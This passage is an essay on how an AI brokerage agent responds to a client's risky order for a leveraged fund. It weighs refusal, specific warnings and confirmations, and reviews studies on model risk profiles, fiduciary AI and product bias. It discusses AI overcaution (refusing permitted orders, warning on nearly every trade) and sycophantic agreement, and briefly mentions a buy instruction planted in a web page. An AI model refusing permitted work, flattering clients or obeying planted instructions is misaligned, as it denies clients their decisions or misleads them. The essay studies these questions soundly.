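Refusal protects clients less than it seems to, because the 68-year-old can open the broker's own app and buy the fund in about a minute, without hearing any more objections. A refusal barely inconveniences a client who understands the risk, but a client who doesn't understand it loses the one conversation that might have helped. Refusing makes more sense when the agent has evidence that the order didn't come from the client. For example, if the instruction to buy came from a web page the agent was reading, the agent should not carry it out and should tell the client what it found.

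These responses apply when the client gives an exact order. An agent told only to "grow my savings" has no specific client decision to respect, and should not choose the tripling fund for someone who lives on their savings.

### An agent that knows the client's finances

Suppose the agent has access to information showing that the client is 68, has $500,000 and withdraws $25,000 a year, and the client has said in earlier conversations that they have no pension. The client's order would put 60 percent of their savings into a fund that fell about 44 percent between July and November 2026. If the agent placed the order without comment, it would be ignoring facts the client has shared.

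The agent should explain what the risk means for this client rather than give a generic warning about past performance. A repeat of that fall would cost the client about $131,000, more than five years of withdrawals. The agent could add that the fund may not recover when the index does, and that an order of about $57,000 would limit the loss from the same fall to one year's withdrawals.

The agent should then ask what the money is for, because account data won't show that. The client might want to make the savings last, leave something to a grandchild or enjoy a bet. If the client says that the fund will make the savings last longer, the agent should explain why it could easily make them run out sooner. If the client says that a pension covers the bills, most of the concern disappears, and the agent can place the order after making sure the client knows about the daily reset.

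For a client without a pension, the stakes justify a recorded confirmation. The British practice of having clients explain the decision in their own words would work well, since the agent can read the answer and immediately correct a mistake such as "it always comes back." A client who writes "I know I could lose half of this and have to live on less" has understood the important part.

A day's delay is harder to justify once the client has given a clear answer. The price could move either way during the wait, and someone who has made an informed decision shouldn't have to take that risk. The agent could instead let clients choose a waiting period in advance, for instance on any order above a quarter of their savings. Clients who chose the wait when they were calm would have a reason to accept it when they are excited about an investment.

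If the client confirms, the agent should place the full order and not raise the same concern again unless something important changes, such as the client doubling the position or starting to withdraw more.

An order may conflict with something the client said earlier. For example, the client may have told the agent in March that they wanted to avoid risk. Under the October Model Spec, OpenAI's models should use such memories without letting them override the details of a request. The agent therefore shouldn't reject the order because of what the client said in March, or assume that the client has changed. It should ask the client which statement is right, the approach that worked in the scripted test by Bakshi and colleagues.

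### An agent that knows only the order

Suppose the agent sees an account with $300,000 in cash and an instruction to invest it all in the fund. The cash could be 60 percent of the client's savings or 3 percent of a $10 million fortune. The agent can tell that the fund is risky, but not whether the order is unwise.

It would be a mistake for an agent to guess at missing information about a client. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) gave three models a standard investing questionnaire. Llama's answers were fairly conservative, Gemini's were moderate, and GPT's were moderately aggressive and varied the most. If agents fell back on tendencies like these, a client's protection would depend partly on which model they had picked. FINRA forbids brokers to make assumptions about facts a client withholds, and the same rule would suit agents.

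Instead of requesting a full financial profile, the agent may only need to ask, "If you lost half of this money, would you have to change how you live?" The client can answer without revealing a bank balance. A second question could check whether the client understands the daily reset, as European brokers do for complex products. The answers are better than nothing, but they won't always be right, because people overestimate how well they understand investments and probably also how well they would cope with a loss.

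If the client answers "yes" to the first question, the agent is in much the same position as one that knows the client's finances, and it should ask for confirmation. If the client answers "no", the agent can explain the daily reset in a sentence or two and place the order.

If the client refuses to answer, the agent should say that it can't judge whether the client can afford the loss, describe the product's main risk, and place the order if the client still wants it. This is close to what a European broker does when a client won't take the appropriateness test. Refusing the order would punish people for guarding their privacy, and most of them could place it themselves.

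Many agents will fall between these two cases because they can read only some of the client's accounts. Partial knowledge can be more dangerous than none if it leads the agent to skip the question. For example, a client with $500,000 at one broker might have debts that the agent can't see.

### Should agents owe their users loyalty?

Some scholars want to build duties like an adviser's into AI systems. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) propose a procedure for designing and auditing such systems. The designer studies the setting in which people will use the system, identifies whom it serves, and works out their best interests. The designer must then make the system loyal to those interests and appropriately careful in pursuing them. Benthall and Shekman see this partly as a remedy for the weakness of consent, since few people understand a complex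 system well enough to meaningfully agree to its terms.

Financial law separates loyalty from care, and the objections differ between the two duties. A loyal agent doesn't steer clients toward products that pay its developer or broker, and doesn't flatter them to keep their business. It can meet these requirements without knowing how much money they have. The duty of care requires the agent to judge whether an investment fits the client, so it needs personal information.

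The worry that fiduciary agents would need intrusive profiles applies mostly to the duty of care. It's a serious worry because an agent's developer may receive everything the agent reads, and the study by Takayanagi and colleagues suggests that an inaccurate profile can lead clients to worse choices than no profile. But the amount of information an agent needs depends on its job. An agent that takes only exact orders can ask just a question or two about the unusual ones, while one that manages a retiree's savings needs to know much more.

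A popular model could be overcautious with millions of people at once, whereas an overcautious human adviser affects perhaps a hundred clients, who can find a bolder adviser. In the experiment by Bakshi and colleagues, adding one line to the prompt raised the recommended stock allocation for the most cautious clients from 4 to 22 percent. If 100,000 such clients each had $50,000 and followed the advice, that edit would move $900 million into the stock market. Shared preferences for particular products could also concentrate capital and distort prices, according to *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025).

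OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* gives a related reason for having models follow instructions. The company argues that if it trained them to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. This is a good argument against having agents refuse unwise orders, but a much weaker one against having them mention a risk, because people who hear the same warning can still make different decisions.

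But clients start to ignore warnings they see too often. About 95 percent of the recommendations in the study by Winder and colleagues came with a disclaimer, and a reader who sees one on nearly every recommendation learns nothing from it about a particular investment. The only real remedy is to warn rarely and specifically. An agent that comments on about one order in fifty, and says how many dollars the client could lose, is more likely to be heeded than one that comments on every trade. Developers would have to accept that some clients will lose money on orders the agent placed without comment.

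Commercial interests may distort how an AI company's agent responds to an unwise instruction. A company that fears lawsuits has a reason to make its agent warn too often. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. A company that wants customers to return has a reason to make its agent agree with them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which users rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use such systems again. The participants who preferred the cheerful adviser also fit this pattern.

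These incentives are the best argument for a duty of loyalty, because users can't reliably detect the problem and competition may reward it. The duty would have to bind a company, since a court can't fine a language model. It also wouldn't prevent all bad advice, because some bad advice doesn't come from a conflict of interest. The models in *Biased echoes* favored American technology shares, apparently without anyone paying for that bias, and many of the Canadian advisers who gave poor advice sincerely believed in it.

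Calling an agent a fiduciary doesn't make it behave like one either. When Bakshi and colleagues told the models to act in the client's best interest, changing the client's risk answer still shifted the advice about as much as it did without that instruction. Measuring the behavior is more promising and can be inexpensive. Their main audit of seven models took about 47,000 requests and cost roughly $98. Before putting an agent in its app, a broker could run a similar test on unwise orders by varying the client's savings and checking whether the agent's response changes when it should.
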